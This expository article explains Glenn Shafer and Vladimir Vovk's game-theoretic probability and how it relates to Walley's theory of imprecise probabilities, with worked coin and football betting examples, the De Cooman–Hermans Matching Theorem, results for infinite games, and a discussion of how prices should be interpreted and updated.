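# Glenn Shafer's game-theoretic probability and the theory of imprecise probabilities

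## What are upper and lower prices, and what are imprecise probabilities?

Imprecise probability is the part of probability theory that describes uncertainty about an event with two numbers, a lower and an upper one, instead of the single number used in the standard theory. In the best known of several such theories, the statistician Peter Walley interprets the two numbers as the prices at which a person will buy and sell bets. Glenn Shafer, a statistician and emeritus professor at Rutgers Business School, and Vladimir Vovk, a computer scientist at Royal Holloway, University of London, arrived at similar pairs of numbers in a different way. They rebuilt probability theory on a betting game in which many events have only an upper and a lower price. Gert de Cooman, a researcher at Ghent University, has worked with his colleagues on joining the two theories.

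Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A player called Forecaster will buy the ticket for 0.4 and sell it for 0.6, but will not trade at prices in between. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended the view that a probability is a fair betting price. On that view, someone with an ordinary probability of 0.5 for heads would both buy and sell the ticket at 0.5.

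The gap lets Forecaster express something that the single price leaves out. Suppose Forecaster has watched one coin land ten thousand times, half of them heads, and knows nothing about a second coin except that its owner may have bent it. A probability of 0.5 for the next toss is a natural answer for both coins. With two prices Forecaster can quote 0.49 and 0.51 for the first coin and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. (A Bayesian can register the difference too, but only in bets on several tosses. It leaves no trace in the price of this one ticket.)

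What do the two prices commit Forecaster to? De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock (2023), in *Randomness and imprecision*, give the answer in general form. An opponent, Skeptic, may sell Forecaster any number of tickets at 0.4 or less, buy any number at 0.6 or more, and combine the two. If X stands for the ticket's payoff, Skeptic can therefore gain any amount of the form

α(q − X) + β(X − r), with q ≤ 0.4, r ≥ 0.6 and α, β ≥ 0.

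These are exactly the bets whose expected value for Skeptic is zero or less under every probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6. Checking the two ends of the interval is enough. A bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 3 on tails passes, because its expected value is 0 when heads has probability 0.6 and −1 when heads has probability 0.4. Skeptic can make this bet by buying five tickets at 0.6. An even-money bet of 1 on heads fails, because Skeptic would expect to gain 0.2 when heads has probability 0.6. The two prices and the interval of probabilities therefore contain the same information.

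### The betting game

In the introductory chapter of *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!*, Shafer and Vovk (2001) extend this kind of betting to many rounds. They credit the French mathematician Jean Ville, whose 1939 book brought the mathematics of betting strategies into probability theory. A player called Skeptic bets on what will happen next, and a second player, World, decides what does happen. Shafer and Vovk often divide World into Forecaster, who sets the prices, and Reality, which stands for whatever settles the outcome. In one of their examples, Forecaster announces odds for rain each evening, Skeptic bets for or against rain or stays out, and the next day it rains or it doesn't. Everyone sees each move as soon as a player makes it. Skeptic's money is imaginary, and Shafer and Vovk picture a scientist who tests a theory by betting against its predictions.

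The protocol is the set of rules for what can happen next and which bets Skeptic may make. In a very simple protocol from Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla's *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (2009), Forecaster names a single price μ, Skeptic buys M tickets at that price (a negative M means selling), and Reality announces a payoff y between 0 and 1. Skeptic's capital then changes by M(y − μ). To cover the coin with two prices, we only need to let Skeptic buy at one price and sell at another. Shafer and Vovk let Skeptic combine the available bets and scale them up or down, but they don't require a round to offer any particular number of bets, and some rounds may offer none.

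The possible histories of a game with several rounds form a tree, which *Imprecise probability trees* (De Cooman and Hermans, 2008) describes. Each node is a situation, which records everything Reality has done so far, and a path is a complete history from the first node to the last. Reality's options may depend on its earlier moves but not on Skeptic's bets. A strategy for Skeptic names a bet for every situation before the game ends, so it determines how much Skeptic has won or lost at each point of each path.

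Now take any payoff f that depends on the path. Its two prices are

upper price of f = inf{α : some strategy makes α + its gains ≥ f on every path},

lower price of f = −(upper price of −f).

The upper price of f is the least starting capital with which Skeptic can be sure to end with at least f, whatever Reality does. (Strictly, it is an infimum, so Skeptic may need slightly more.) Equivalently, it is the lowest price at which Skeptic could sell f to an outsider without risk. The lower price is the highest price Skeptic could safely pay an outsider for f. In the coin example, Skeptic can safely sell a ticket to an outsider for 0.6 by buying one from Forecaster to cover it. Skeptic can safely pay an outsider at most 0.4 for a ticket, because that is what Forecaster will pay for it.

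In a game with two tosses, Forecaster quotes 0.4 and 0.6 each time, and f pays 1 if both tosses land heads. Skeptic starts with 0.36 and spends it all on six-tenths of a ticket. If the first toss lands heads, Skeptic has 0.6, which buys a whole ticket on the second toss, and a second head turns that into 1. Any tail leaves Skeptic with nothing, and f then pays nothing. The upper price is therefore at most 0.36. It cannot be lower, because if heads had probability 0.6 on each toss, no bet on offer would favour Skeptic, and f would pay 0.36 on average. The same reasoning with the price 0.4 gives a lower price of 0.16.

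Shafer and colleagues trace this way of working to Blaise Pascal's 1654 letters to Pierre Fermat about an interrupted game for 64 pistoles. Paul needed two more rounds to win, and his opponent Peter needed one. Pascal worked backwards from the end of the game. If Paul won the next round, he would have an even chance of the 64 pistoles, which was worth 32. Before that round he had an even chance of reaching that position, so his position was worth 16. Pascal got a single answer because there was only one price at each step.

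Nothing said so far guarantees that the lower price is no higher than the upper one. If Forecaster bought tickets at 0.6 and sold them at 0.4, Skeptic could buy one, sell it back and gain 0.2. Shafer and Vovk call a protocol coherent when it gives Skeptic no such chance to make money for certain. In a coherent protocol, suppose Skeptic combines a strategy that turns the upper price of f into at least f with one that turns the upper price of −f into at least −f. Skeptic then starts with the sum of the two upper prices and ends with at least zero. That sum cannot be negative, because Skeptic would then be certain to profit. Since the lower price of f is minus the upper price of −f, it follows that the lower price of f does not exceed the upper.

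Much of the later mathematics concerns supermartingales. A supermartingale is a quantity whose next change has an upper expectation of at most zero in every situation. In the coin game, its next change must average zero or less under every probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6. Skeptic's capital is the standard example. If Skeptic buys one ticket per toss at 0.6, he gains 0.4 on heads and loses 0.6 on tails, which averages 0 if the probability of heads is 0.6 and −0.2 if it is 0.4. De Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, therefore describe supermartingales as the betting strategies that the forecasts make available.

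### Walley's theory

Walley needs no opponent and no sequence of rounds. His basic object is the gamble, a payoff whose amount depends on an outcome not yet known (Shafer and Vovk call the same thing a variable). He measures payoffs in units of utility, so that twice the payoff is worth twice as much to the person concerned. A person's uncertainty then appears in the set of gambles that the person finds desirable, meaning acceptable as they stand. In Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, such a set is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

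- A gamble that loses in some outcomes and gains in none is not desirable.
- A gamble that gains in some outcomes and loses in none is desirable.
- Any positive multiple of a desirable gamble is desirable.
- The sum of two desirable gambles is desirable.

Buying X at 0.6 and selling it at 0.4 also breaks these axioms, because it amounts to accepting both X − 0.6 and 0.4 − X, which add up to a certain loss of 0.2. But the axioms allow a person to accept neither a gamble nor its opposite, so a person can remain undecided.

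From the desirable gambles Walley derives prices:

lower prevision of f = sup{α : f − α is acceptable},

upper prevision of f = inf{α : α − f is acceptable}.

The lower prevision is the highest price at which the person will buy f, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which the person will sell it. In the coin example, Forecaster accepts the gambles X − 0.4 and 0.6 − X. Walley's rule for drawing consequences, natural extension, adds only the gambles that Forecaster must also accept under the axioms. The ticket's lower and upper previsions are therefore 0.4 and 0.6.

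The prices can also be represented by a credal set, which is the set of all probability distributions under which every desirable gamble has an expected value of at least zero. For the coin, X − 0.4 rules out any probability of heads below 0.4, and 0.6 − X rules out any above 0.6, which leaves the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6. A credal set contains the distributions compatible with what the person knows. It is closed and convex, where "convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The lower prevision of a gamble is its smallest expected value over the credal set, and the upper prevision is its largest. Walley gives a one-to-one correspondence between coherent lower previsions and credal sets, so a user can work with whichever is easier. A credal set does not rank its members, so Forecaster's prices give no reason to think that 0.5 is a better guess than 0.41.

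Unlike expected values, lower previsions need not add up. A ticket on heads and a ticket on tails each have a lower prevision of 0.4, but the pair has a lower prevision of 1 because together they pay 1 for certain. Coherence requires only that the lower prevision of a sum be at least as great as the sum of the lower previsions. If these two quantities are always equal, buying and selling prices are the same, and we return to de Finetti's single fair price. The vacuous model is the opposite extreme, in which a person pays no more for a gamble than its worst outcome and sells it for no less than its best. De Cooman and Hermans treat this as the model of complete ignorance.

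Prices for gambles can preserve information that lower and upper probabilities for events lose, though the probabilities look simpler. Walley illustrates this with a football match. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. These judgements imply probabilities between 1/3 and 1/2 for a win, between 1/4 and 1/2 for a draw, and between 0 and 1/3 for a loss. But these six bounds alone allow a draw to be more probable than a win. So a gamble that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lower prevision of 0 under the original judgements but −1/6 under the bounds.

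Shafer also developed a third theory with lower and upper probabilities, which is easily confused with the other two. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), he built a theory of belief functions on earlier work by the statistician Arthur Dempster. If a witness who is reliable with probability 0.7 reports that a burglary was an inside job, the report justifies a degree of belief of 0.7 in that claim. The other 0.3 stays uncommitted and does not count as belief that an outsider did it, so the claim has a lower probability of 0.7 and an upper probability of 1. Mathematically, belief functions are a special kind of coherent lower probability in Walley's sense. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Shafer nevertheless describes Walley's as "a different theory, with a different scale of canonical examples". Shafer compares evidence with stories about sometimes reliable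 witnesses or randomly chosen codes, and he combines separate bodies of evidence by Dempster's rule. His work on the betting game came later and grew out of his correspondence with Vovk in the 1990s.

### Weakened axioms and missing bets

The standard theory rests on axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, which give every event a single number as its probability. In *Game-theoretic probability*, their chapter for the handbook *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Vovk and Shafer distinguish their approach from the usual approach to imprecise probability, which weakens these axioms to allow intervals. In their approach, which they call "constructive", one specifies a game and works out what Skeptic can do in it. Intervals then appear wherever the bets on offer are too few to fix a price.

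In a variation on the football match, Forecaster offers one ticket, which pays 1 for a home win, 0.5 for a draw and nothing for a loss, and both buys and sells it at 0.5. This single price does not settle the probability of a home win. Skeptic can cover a payoff of 1 on a win by buying the ticket for 0.5, and no smaller amount is enough, so the upper probability is 0.5. The lower probability is 0, because if Skeptic paid anything for that payoff and the match was drawn, bets on the ticket would break even and could not recover the loss. The draw itself has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. If Forecaster also buys and sells a second ticket, which pays 1 on a draw alone, at 0.2, the upper and lower probabilities become equal for each result, at 0.4 for a win, 0.2 for a draw and 0.4 for a loss.

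The first version of the match involves a missing bet, not an unsure forecaster. *Game-theoretic probability*, a page from the Mexican mathematics research centre CIMAT, makes the general point that upper and lower probabilities emerge from the structure of the game. They may describe somebody's beliefs, but they don't have to. Shafer and Vovk allow the prices to come from a scientific theory, a financial market or a person's own judgement.

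The contrast with weakened axioms applies less well to Walley than to work that starts from intervals. His rules for lower previsions do relax the rules for ordinary expected values, but he can derive them from acceptable bets, in a tradition that De Cooman and Hermans trace to Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Peter Williams. In his theory too, upper and lower prices can differ simply because a person has made too few judgements. The firmer difference is that Walley's prices come from the bets a person accepts, whereas Shafer and Vovk's come from the bets a protocol makes available to Skeptic.

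## Do the two theories give the same numbers?

The two theories give the same numbers for games that end after a limited number of rounds. Every bet Skeptic makes needs someone to take the other side, and in Walley's terms this is a person who accepts gambles. De Cooman and Hermans used this observation to prove that the theories agree. For games without end, the Ghent researchers have proved agreement with the usual measure-theoretic account for most payoffs that matter in practice, but not yet for all.

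### The Matching Theorem

De Cooman and Hermans put four conditions on the protocol:

- The number of moves Reality makes has a fixed limit, although at any single step Reality may have infinitely many options.
- Skeptic may add bets together and multiply a bet by any non-negative number. In geometric terms, his moves form a convex cone.
- His gains are linear in his moves, so a combination of bets gains the same combination of the separate gains.
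- Whatever bet Skeptic makes, Reality has a reply that leaves him no richer.

The last condition is coherence, applied one step at a time.

Before the game starts, Forecaster commits to a coherent set of acceptable gambles on Reality's next move for each situation where the game is still going. Accepting a gamble h in situation t means accepting a bet on Reality's whole path. The bet pays h if Reality reaches t and is called off if it doesn't.

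What do these separate commitments imply for a payoff that depends on the whole path? De Cooman and Hermans answer with natural extension, now applied to whole paths. The smallest coherent set of gambles that contains all of Forecaster's commitments has a simple form. Pick one accepted gamble in each situation, and let G be the total they pay along a path. Forecaster must accept a gamble on paths exactly when, for some such choice, it pays at least G on every path. Hence

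lower prevision of f = sup{α : f − α ≥ G on every path, for some choice of accepted gambles}.

If K stands for the gains of a strategy for Skeptic, we can write the lower price in almost the same way:

lower price of f = sup{α : f − α ≥ −K on every path, for some strategy}.

The formulas coincide if G = −K, which only means that Forecaster gains what Skeptic loses. The Matching Theorem states that for every coherent protocol there is a Forecaster of this kind whose lower previsions equal the protocol's lower prices in every situation before the end. Conversely, for every such Forecaster there is a coherent protocol whose lower prices equal Forecaster's lower previsions in those situations. The upper values then match too.

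We can turn Forecaster's accepted gambles into a protocol by giving Skeptic a move with gain −h for each accepted gamble h. Walley's axioms on sums and multiples ensure that these gains form the required convex cone. His ban on gambles that can only lose ensures that Reality can always deny Skeptic a gain.

The other direction, in which each of Skeptic's gains changes sign and becomes a gamble for Forecaster, can violate Walley's axioms. Suppose a protocol gives Skeptic free tickets on heads. The protocol is coherent, because Reality can choose tails, but Forecaster would be accepting a gamble that loses 1 on heads and gains nothing on tails, which the axioms forbid. De Cooman and Hermans fix this by adding a small positive amount to each gamble and including every gamble that cannot lose. Forecaster then sells the ticket at any positive price but won't give it away, and the ticket's upper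 prevision is still 0. Because the game has a limited number of rounds, the small amounts along a path can add up to as little as we like, so no price changes.

### Infinitely many outcomes in one step

If some step has infinitely many outcomes, the two theories give the same numbers only under one more assumption. Suppose Reality first names a whole number, about which Forecaster has no opinion, and then tosses a coin. After hearing the number, whatever it is, Forecaster will pay 0.4 for a ticket on heads. Will Forecaster also pay 0.4 before hearing it?

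Skeptic can plan for every number at once, so the lower price of the ticket is 0.4. Walley's basic axioms allow only finite sums. Forecaster's commitments for the numbers 1 to 1,000 don't cover 1,001, and no finite collection of commitments covers every number. With those axioms alone, the lower prevision of the ticket would be 0.

De Cooman and Hermans close the gap with an assumption called cut conglomerability. A cut is a set of situations such that every path passes through exactly one of them, like the situations just after Reality names a number. If Forecaster accepts a gamble contingent on each situation in a cut, cut conglomerability requires Forecaster to accept it outright. Walley required this for every way of dividing up the possibilities, a much stronger and more controversial demand that de Finetti and Williams did not make. De Cooman and Hermans restrict it to cuts because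 Forecaster only needs to condition on the situation Reality has reached. When every step has finitely many outcomes, cut conglomerability follows from the axiom on sums.

### Working backwards

Nobody has to search through all of Skeptic's strategies to find these prices. De Cooman and Hermans prove a concatenation formula: for any cut between the present situation and the end,

lower prevision of f now = lower prevision now of (the lower prevision f will have at the cut).

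We can start from the known payoffs at the end of each path and work back one step at a time, using only Forecaster's prices for the next move.

In Walley's theory generally, the left side can be larger than the right. De Cooman and Hermans show this with an urn of red, green and blue balls. Someone will bet on each colour at rates up to 1/4, so green has a lower probability of 1/4. A colour-blind observer then reports only whether the ball is blue. If it isn't, the lower probability of green is 1/3, and if it is, 0. Treating those two values as payoffs and pricing them gives 1/6 instead of 1/4. This is too low because it combines two incompatible worst cases, one where blue has probability 1/2 and one where red does. This cannot happen in a tree with separate prices at each step, because the choice of distribution in one situation doesn't restrict the choice in another.

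The paper's main illustration is a series of coins that somebody tosses until one lands tails or the coins run out. Forecaster thinks that the probability of heads on each toss is between 1/2 − δ and 1/2 + δ. With δ = 0.1, the prices of a ticket on heads are again 0.4 and 0.6. For a payoff worth a on heads and b on tails, the one-step lower prevision is

0.8 × (a + b)/2 + 0.2 × min(a, b),

and the upper prevision has max in place of min.

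With three coins, the payoff is 1 if all land heads and 0 otherwise. If the first lands heads, two tosses remain, and the payoff's lower and upper values are those already found for two heads, 0.16 and 0.36. If the first lands tails, both values are 0. The one-step formulas then give three heads a lower probability of 0.4³ = 0.064 and an upper probability of 0.6³ = 0.216.

Skeptic can reach the payoff from 0.216 by spending everything on each toss:

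| Toss | Capital before | Tickets bought at 0.6 | Capital after heads | Capital after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.216 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Second | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Skeptic can also hedge at the lower price. He pays an outsider 0.064 for the payoff and recovers the money by selling Forecaster 0.16 tickets on the first coin at 0.4 each. If the first coin lands heads, he owes 0.16, which he raises by selling 0.4 tickets on the second. If the second also lands heads, he owes 0.4, which he raises by selling one ticket on the third. If the third lands heads too, he owes 1, which the outsider pays him. If any coin lands tails, he owes nothing and receives nothing.

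The recursion needs prices for gambles even when the question is about an event. One step back from the end, we already have to price a payoff of 0.4 or 0, which is not a bet on an event at unit stakes. The recursion also saves work. The lower probability is the smallest value we can get from an ordinary probability tree by choosing one distribution from Forecaster's credal set in each situation. With only the two extreme distributions for each coin, there are eight such trees for three coins and more than a million for twenty, while the recursion takes one step per coin.

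### Games without end

Some questions, such as how long a coin will take to land heads, have no last round to work back from. De Cooman and Hermans warned that their match between the two theories becomes less immediate for such questions. Shafer and Vovk implicitly require more than Walley's axioms plus cut conglomerability, so their lower prices can be higher than the lower previsions.

T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes*, studied the case where each step has finitely many outcomes. They first checked that the two theories still agree about a single step. Shafer and Vovk's axioms for one-step upper expectations also cover infinite payoffs. T'Joens and colleagues weakened these axioms slightly, without changing any price for the whole game, and showed that the weaker axioms are equivalent to Walley's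 coherence plus a continuity condition. The prices of bounded gambles then determine the prices of all other payoffs that have a lower bound.

For whole paths they define

upper expectation of f in s = inf{M(s) : M is a supermartingale with a lower bound, and lim inf M ≥ f on every path through s}.

This extends the upper price to a game that never ends. Skeptic's capital M may fluctuate forever, so the definition uses its limit inferior, roughly the highest level that his capital eventually stays above.

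The lower bound on M limits how much Skeptic can borrow. Without it, the upper expectation can fall below the lower one. Suppose tickets on a fair coin are priced at 0.5, and let f be 1 if heads ever comes up and minus infinity if it never does. Skeptic can start with nothing, bet 1 on heads at even odds, double the bet after each loss and stop when he wins. He ends with 1 if heads ever comes up, and otherwise his debt grows without limit. His capital therefore matches f on every path, so the upper expectation is at most 0. To hedge −f, he can start with −0.99, which is 0.01 above −1, and bet that margin on tails. The margin doubles with each tails, and he stops at the first heads, which leaves him with −1. If heads never comes up, his capital grows without limit, so the lower expectation is at least 0.99. A limit on borrowing rules out the first strategy, and both expectations are then 1.

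### Infinite capital

In earlier work, both groups allowed Skeptic only finite capital. Shafer and Vovk allow infinite values in their 2019 book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance*. T'Joens and colleagues did the same in 2020 but said it was unclear what infinite capital would mean for a real bettor.

Their reason was that continuity fails. Suppose Forecaster is certain that the first outcome will be 0 and will give away a ticket that pays n if it is 1, however large n is. Each such ticket has an upper expectation of 0. The limit of these tickets pays infinity if the outcome is 1, and Skeptic can match it only by having infinite capital immediately after that outcome. If his capital must stay finite, no strategy works, and the upper expectation of the limit is infinity instead of 0.

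T'Joens and De Bock (2021), in *Global Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, found a way to keep capital finite. They price bounded gambles by ordinary finite betting, then price an unbounded payoff by capping it and letting the cap rise. In the example, every capped ticket has an upper expectation of 0, so the uncapped one does too. This method gives the same numbers as allowing infinite capital, for every payoff. T'Joens and De Bock prefer it because each supermartingale still describes betting that a person could do with money. For bounded gambles, allowing infinite capital makes no difference, since Skeptic can discard any capital above the largest possible payoff and still have enough to cover it.

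### Which limits are safe

With either definition, if payoffs with a common lower bound increase towards f, their upper expectations increase to that of f. The corresponding property can fail for decreasing sequences, but T'Joens and colleagues proved that it holds when each payoff is bounded above and finitary, meaning that it depends on only finitely many steps. For example, our coin has lower and upper probabilities of heads of 0.4 and 0.6, so the upper probability of no heads in the first n tosses is 0.6ⁿ. This shrinks to 0 as n grows, so "heads never comes up" has an upper probability of 0.

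Without the restriction to finitary payoffs, the result can fail. Suppose Forecaster makes no real commitment about the coin, and let fₙ pay 1 if the first head comes after toss n. On any path fₙ is eventually 0, because either the first head has already come or it never comes. Yet the upper expectation of fₙ is 1 for every n, because nothing in Forecaster's prices counts against Reality delaying the first head past toss n. The theorem doesn't apply because no fixed number of tosses always settles whether fₙ pays.

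### Getting the same number from axioms

A person who sets prices in Walley's manner may ask why a betting game with infinitely many rounds should dictate them. T'Joens and De Bock answer with five axioms for upper expectations of payoffs that depend on the whole path:

1. For a gamble on the next step alone, the upper expectation is the one Forecaster gave for that step.
2. In a given situation, only the payoff's values on paths through that situation count.
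3. The upper expectation now is no higher than the upper expectation now of what it will be after the next step.
4. A payoff that is at least as large on every path has at least as large an upper expectation.
5. If finitary gambles with a common lower bound converge to f, the upper expectation of f is no higher than the limit superior of theirs.

The second and third axioms apply only to finitary gambles. T'Joens and De Bock think only finitary gambles have direct practical meaning and treat other payoffs as idealisations. They call the first four axioms "almost unquestionable" and concede that the fifth is open to dispute.

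Several upper expectations may satisfy all five axioms. The largest, which is therefore the most cautious about selling, equals the game-theoretic upper expectation for every payoff. Natural extension likewise kept Forecaster's commitments to a minimum in the finite game. So a person who accepts the fifth axiom and wants to commit to no more than the axioms require will get Shafer and Vovk's numbers without mentioning Skeptic.

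### Agreement with measure theory

There is also a conventional way to compute an upper expectation. Choosing one probability distribution from the credal set in every situation gives an ordinary probability tree, which determines a probability measure on paths and an expected value for f. The upper expectation is the largest expected value (strictly, the supremum) over all such choices. For payoffs too irregular to have an expected value, T'Joens and De Bock use an upper integral, which approximates them from above by payoffs that do have one.

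In *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model* (2020), T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman showed that this measure-theoretic upper expectation satisfies the same five axioms. It can therefore never exceed the game-theoretic one, which is the largest. Whether it can be smaller was the subject of T'Joens and De Bock's 2021 paper, written for ISIPTA, the symposium that researchers on imprecise probability hold every two years. Together the two papers establish that the upper expectations are equal in these cases:

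- for every payoff, if each credal set contains a single distribution;
- for every finitary gamble;
- for every payoff that is the limit of an increasing or a decreasing sequence of finitary gambles;
- for every Borel-measurable payoff with a lower bound.

Borel-measurable payoffs are the ones standard probability theory can handle, and they include nearly every payoff anyone would write down. Lower expectations also agree for finitary gambles and their increasing or decreasing limits. For other measurable payoffs, T'Joens and De Bock prove that both upper and lower expectations agree if the payoff is bounded. A lower bound alone is not enough for their argument, because the lower expectation of f is minus the upper expectation of −f, and if f is bounded only below, −f is bounded only above.

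The number of tosses until the first head is unbounded, but it is the limit of an increasing sequence of finitary gambles, namely the same number capped at 1, 2, 3 and so on. For our coin, its lower expectation is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and its upper expectation is 1/0.4, or 2.5, whether we compute them from Skeptic's strategies or from probability measures. The two methods also agree on long-run averages, such as the limiting share of heads, which are bounded and measurable.

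The proof starts from finitary gambles, for which the two upper expectations were already known to agree, and shows that both are continuous along increasing and decreasing sequences of these gambles. For decreasing sequences, continuity of the measure-theoretic upper expectation requires closed credal sets. Any sequence of probability trees chosen from closed sets has a subsequence that converges to a permitted tree, so there is still a worst case among the permitted trees in the limit. A theorem by Gustave Choquet extends the result to measurable payoffs by approximating them from below. Outside the cases listed, T'Joens and De Bock had neither a proof that the upper expectations are always equal nor an example where they differ.

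Shafer and Vovk's 2019 book had already used Choquet's theorem for a similar comparison. Their result covers only bounded payoffs and puts topological conditions on Forecaster's possible moves, which T'Joens and De Bock do not need. The Ghent proof can be simpler because it assumes, as De Cooman and Hermans did, that Forecaster fixes the prices for every situation in advance. Shafer and Vovk let Forecaster set prices as the game goes on, even in response to Skeptic's earlier bets. For example, a weather forecaster who announces new odds each evening without planning later ones can play their game, but has not supplied the tree of prices that the Ghent theorems require.

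## What do the prices mean, and what has Shafer told the imprecise-probability community?

Every price can be the same in Walley's theory and in Shafer and Vovk's and still mean something different. Suppose again that Forecaster buys tickets on heads at 0.4 and sells them at 0.6. In Walley's theory, these prices are commitments that show what Forecaster believes about the coin. For Shafer and Vovk, they amount to a prediction that nobody will get rich by betting at these prices.

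### Commitments and predictions

The case for Walley's reading starts from how hard it is to find out what people believe. Two people who both call an event "60% likely" may mean different things. A price at which someone will trade has a definite meaning, and careless prices cost money. The reading also explains why prices should be coherent, since an opponent can take money from anyone whose prices lead to a sure loss. It applies to events that happen only once, such as the verdict in a particular trial, and it connects belief with action. De Cooman and Hermans point out that Walley's theory allows indecision, whereas a Bayesian always has a best choice, however little he knows. They do not find the Bayesian account very realistic.

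However, coherent prices can be badly wrong. Someone who keeps buying and selling tickets on heads at 0.9 is coherent even if the coin is fair. An opponent can't be certain of winning on any given toss, but will almost certainly ruin them over many tosses.

Shafer and Vovk connect prices with facts through Cournot's principle, that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Shafer (2008) traced the principle's history in *What is risk?*, for a school in Montpellier held by SIPTA, the Society for Imprecise Probability: Theories and Applications. The French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot wrote in 1843 that a physically impossible event is one whose probability is infinitely small. He thought that nothing else gave the mathematical theory objective value. Émile Borel later proposed thresholds for impossibility, from one in a million on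 the human scale to 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. In 1939 Ville showed that the principle can be stated equivalently in terms of betting.

When an event has an upper probability of 1/1,000, Skeptic can risk only his starting capital of 1 and turn it into 1,000 if the event happens. Conversely, if Skeptic bets at fair prices and never risks more than his starting capital, the probability that he multiplies it by 1,000 is at most 1/1,000. We can therefore restate Cournot's principle as a prediction that a strategy chosen in advance will not multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. For example, Skeptic can bet all his capital against our Forecaster on heads ten times in a row. Ten heads would multiply his capital by (1/0.6)¹⁰, or about 165, so anyone who trusts the price of 0.6 should expect at least one tail.

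This reading works even when the prices come from a scientific theory rather than a person, since large winnings for Skeptic are then evidence against the theory. But it is of little use for a single toss, because at Forecaster's prices one toss can multiply Skeptic's money by at most 1.67, which is too little to discredit Forecaster.

A weak law of large numbers that De Cooman and Hermans prove shows what the choice of reading changes. Suppose Forecaster accepts one purchase in each of N rounds, and the payoffs vary by at most B within a round. Then the event that Forecaster's average gain is at least −ε has a lower probability of at least

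1 − exp(−Nε²/4B²).

If Forecaster pays 0.4 for a ticket on each of 10,000 tosses, the lower probability that at least 35% land heads is about 0.998 or more. In the behavioural reading, Forecaster must be willing to bet on this event at that rate. In Shafer and Vovk's reading, we can expect at least 35% heads because Skeptic has a strategy that would multiply his capital by more than 500 if there were fewer.

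### Whether a person could get rich

In *Subjective Probability and Lower and Upper Prevision*, presented at ISIPTA '03 in Lugano, Gillett, Shafer and Scherl (2003) proposed a reading that combines elements of both. A longer version appeared in a journal the same year. They ask whether a person believes he can make a lot of money at given prices, rather than whether he is willing to pay them. The prices measure his uncertainty if he is convinced that no strategy for exploiting them will make him very rich in the long run. They still express somebody's beliefs, as in Walley's theory, but the belief is the one that Cournot's principle describes.

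One advantage of this interpretation is that it doesn't rely on willingness to bet, which depends on more than belief. Someone may refuse a bet at a price he thinks is right because he dislikes gambling or suspects that whoever offers it knows more than he does. He can still judge whether betting at that price would make him rich.

Gillett and colleagues argue that their reading justifies Walley's updating principle. To see what the principle involves, suppose that on Friday a woman is considering a ticket that pays 1 if the river floods on Sunday, and that it may rain on Saturday. De Cooman and Hermans distinguish three prices she might have for the ticket "given rain":

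- the price she accepts on Friday for a purchase that lapses if it stays dry;
- the price she accepts on Friday for a purchase she will make after hearing that it rained, and nothing else;
- the price she will accept on Saturday, once she has heard that it rained.

Walley's updating principle says, in essence, that the first two prices should be equal.

Shafer's 2008 slides give an argument relevant to this for the simple case where buying and selling prices are equal. Suppose that on Friday, tickets on rain cost 0.5 and tickets that pay only if it both rains and floods cost 0.2. By the usual rule for conditional probability, the price of a flood ticket after rain is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Could somebody get rich by trading at this new price as well as the old ones?

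Suppose one strategy waits for rain and then buys ten flood tickets at 0.4 each, for a total of 4. A second strategy can copy it using only Friday's tickets. It buys ten rain-and-flood tickets for 2 and sells four rain tickets for 2, so its net cost is zero. If it doesn't rain, neither strategy gains or loses. If it rains, the second strategy owes 4 on the rain tickets it sold, which is what the first strategy pays for its flood tickets. If a flood follows, both collect 10. Any strategy that got rich with the help of the new price would therefore have a copy that got rich without it, so if Friday's prices are unbeatable, they remain unbeatable when the new price is added.

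The copy works only if the person following the first strategy learns nothing useful beyond the fact that it rained. If a neighbour phones on Saturday to say that it rained and that water is already over the road, flood tickets at 0.4 become a bargain, but nobody could have placed a matching bet on Friday. Shafer concedes that in practice we always learn more than the event itself, so we have to judge that the rest doesn't matter.

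Gillett and colleagues offer a weaker principle for new information that a person has not anticipated exactly, and they recommend it for planning in event trees. The copying argument suggests why the weaker principle might be enough for planning. A plan made on Friday can respond to rain alone, so Friday's belief that nobody will get rich covers every bet in the plan, even if the news of rain arrives with other news. That belief does not cover someone who changes the plan after the neighbour's call. De Cooman and Hermans also note that inequalities between present and future lower prices appear in this more general setting. A planner who works backwards there gets only a bound on today's price, not the exact value that the concatenation formula gives.

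De Cooman and Hermans presented the first version of their work at ISIPTA '07 in Prague, where Shafer also gave a talk on game-theoretic probability and its applications. In the full version, they call the 2003 paper "very nice" but suspect it confuses two of the three prices. Walley's principle relates two prices that a person sets on Friday, while Gillett and colleagues seem to have had Saturday's price in mind. De Cooman and Hermans see no obvious reason why Saturday's price should equal the other two.

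De Cooman and Hermans keep the usual behavioural reading, which is all the Matching Theorem requires, and condition only on situations, the only events that Forecaster can foresee learning during the game. The reply seems right as a correction of terms, to the extent that the argument concerns bets made on Saturday. But on Saturday a person needs Saturday's price, which De Cooman and Hermans leave open. Gillett and colleagues at least give a condition under which Friday's calculation still holds.

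### Why updating needs a protocol

The question of what we may condition on came up again in a statistics journal. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) found that several rules for updating imprecise probabilities often lead to incompatible conclusions. The rules can also behave strangely, as in dilation, where an interval becomes wider whatever we learn. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, separately tosses a second coin about which we know nothing, and tells us only whether the two match. Before we are told, the first coin's probability of heads is 0.5. If we then update every distribution in the credal set, this probability can be anything from 0 to 1, whether the coins match or not.

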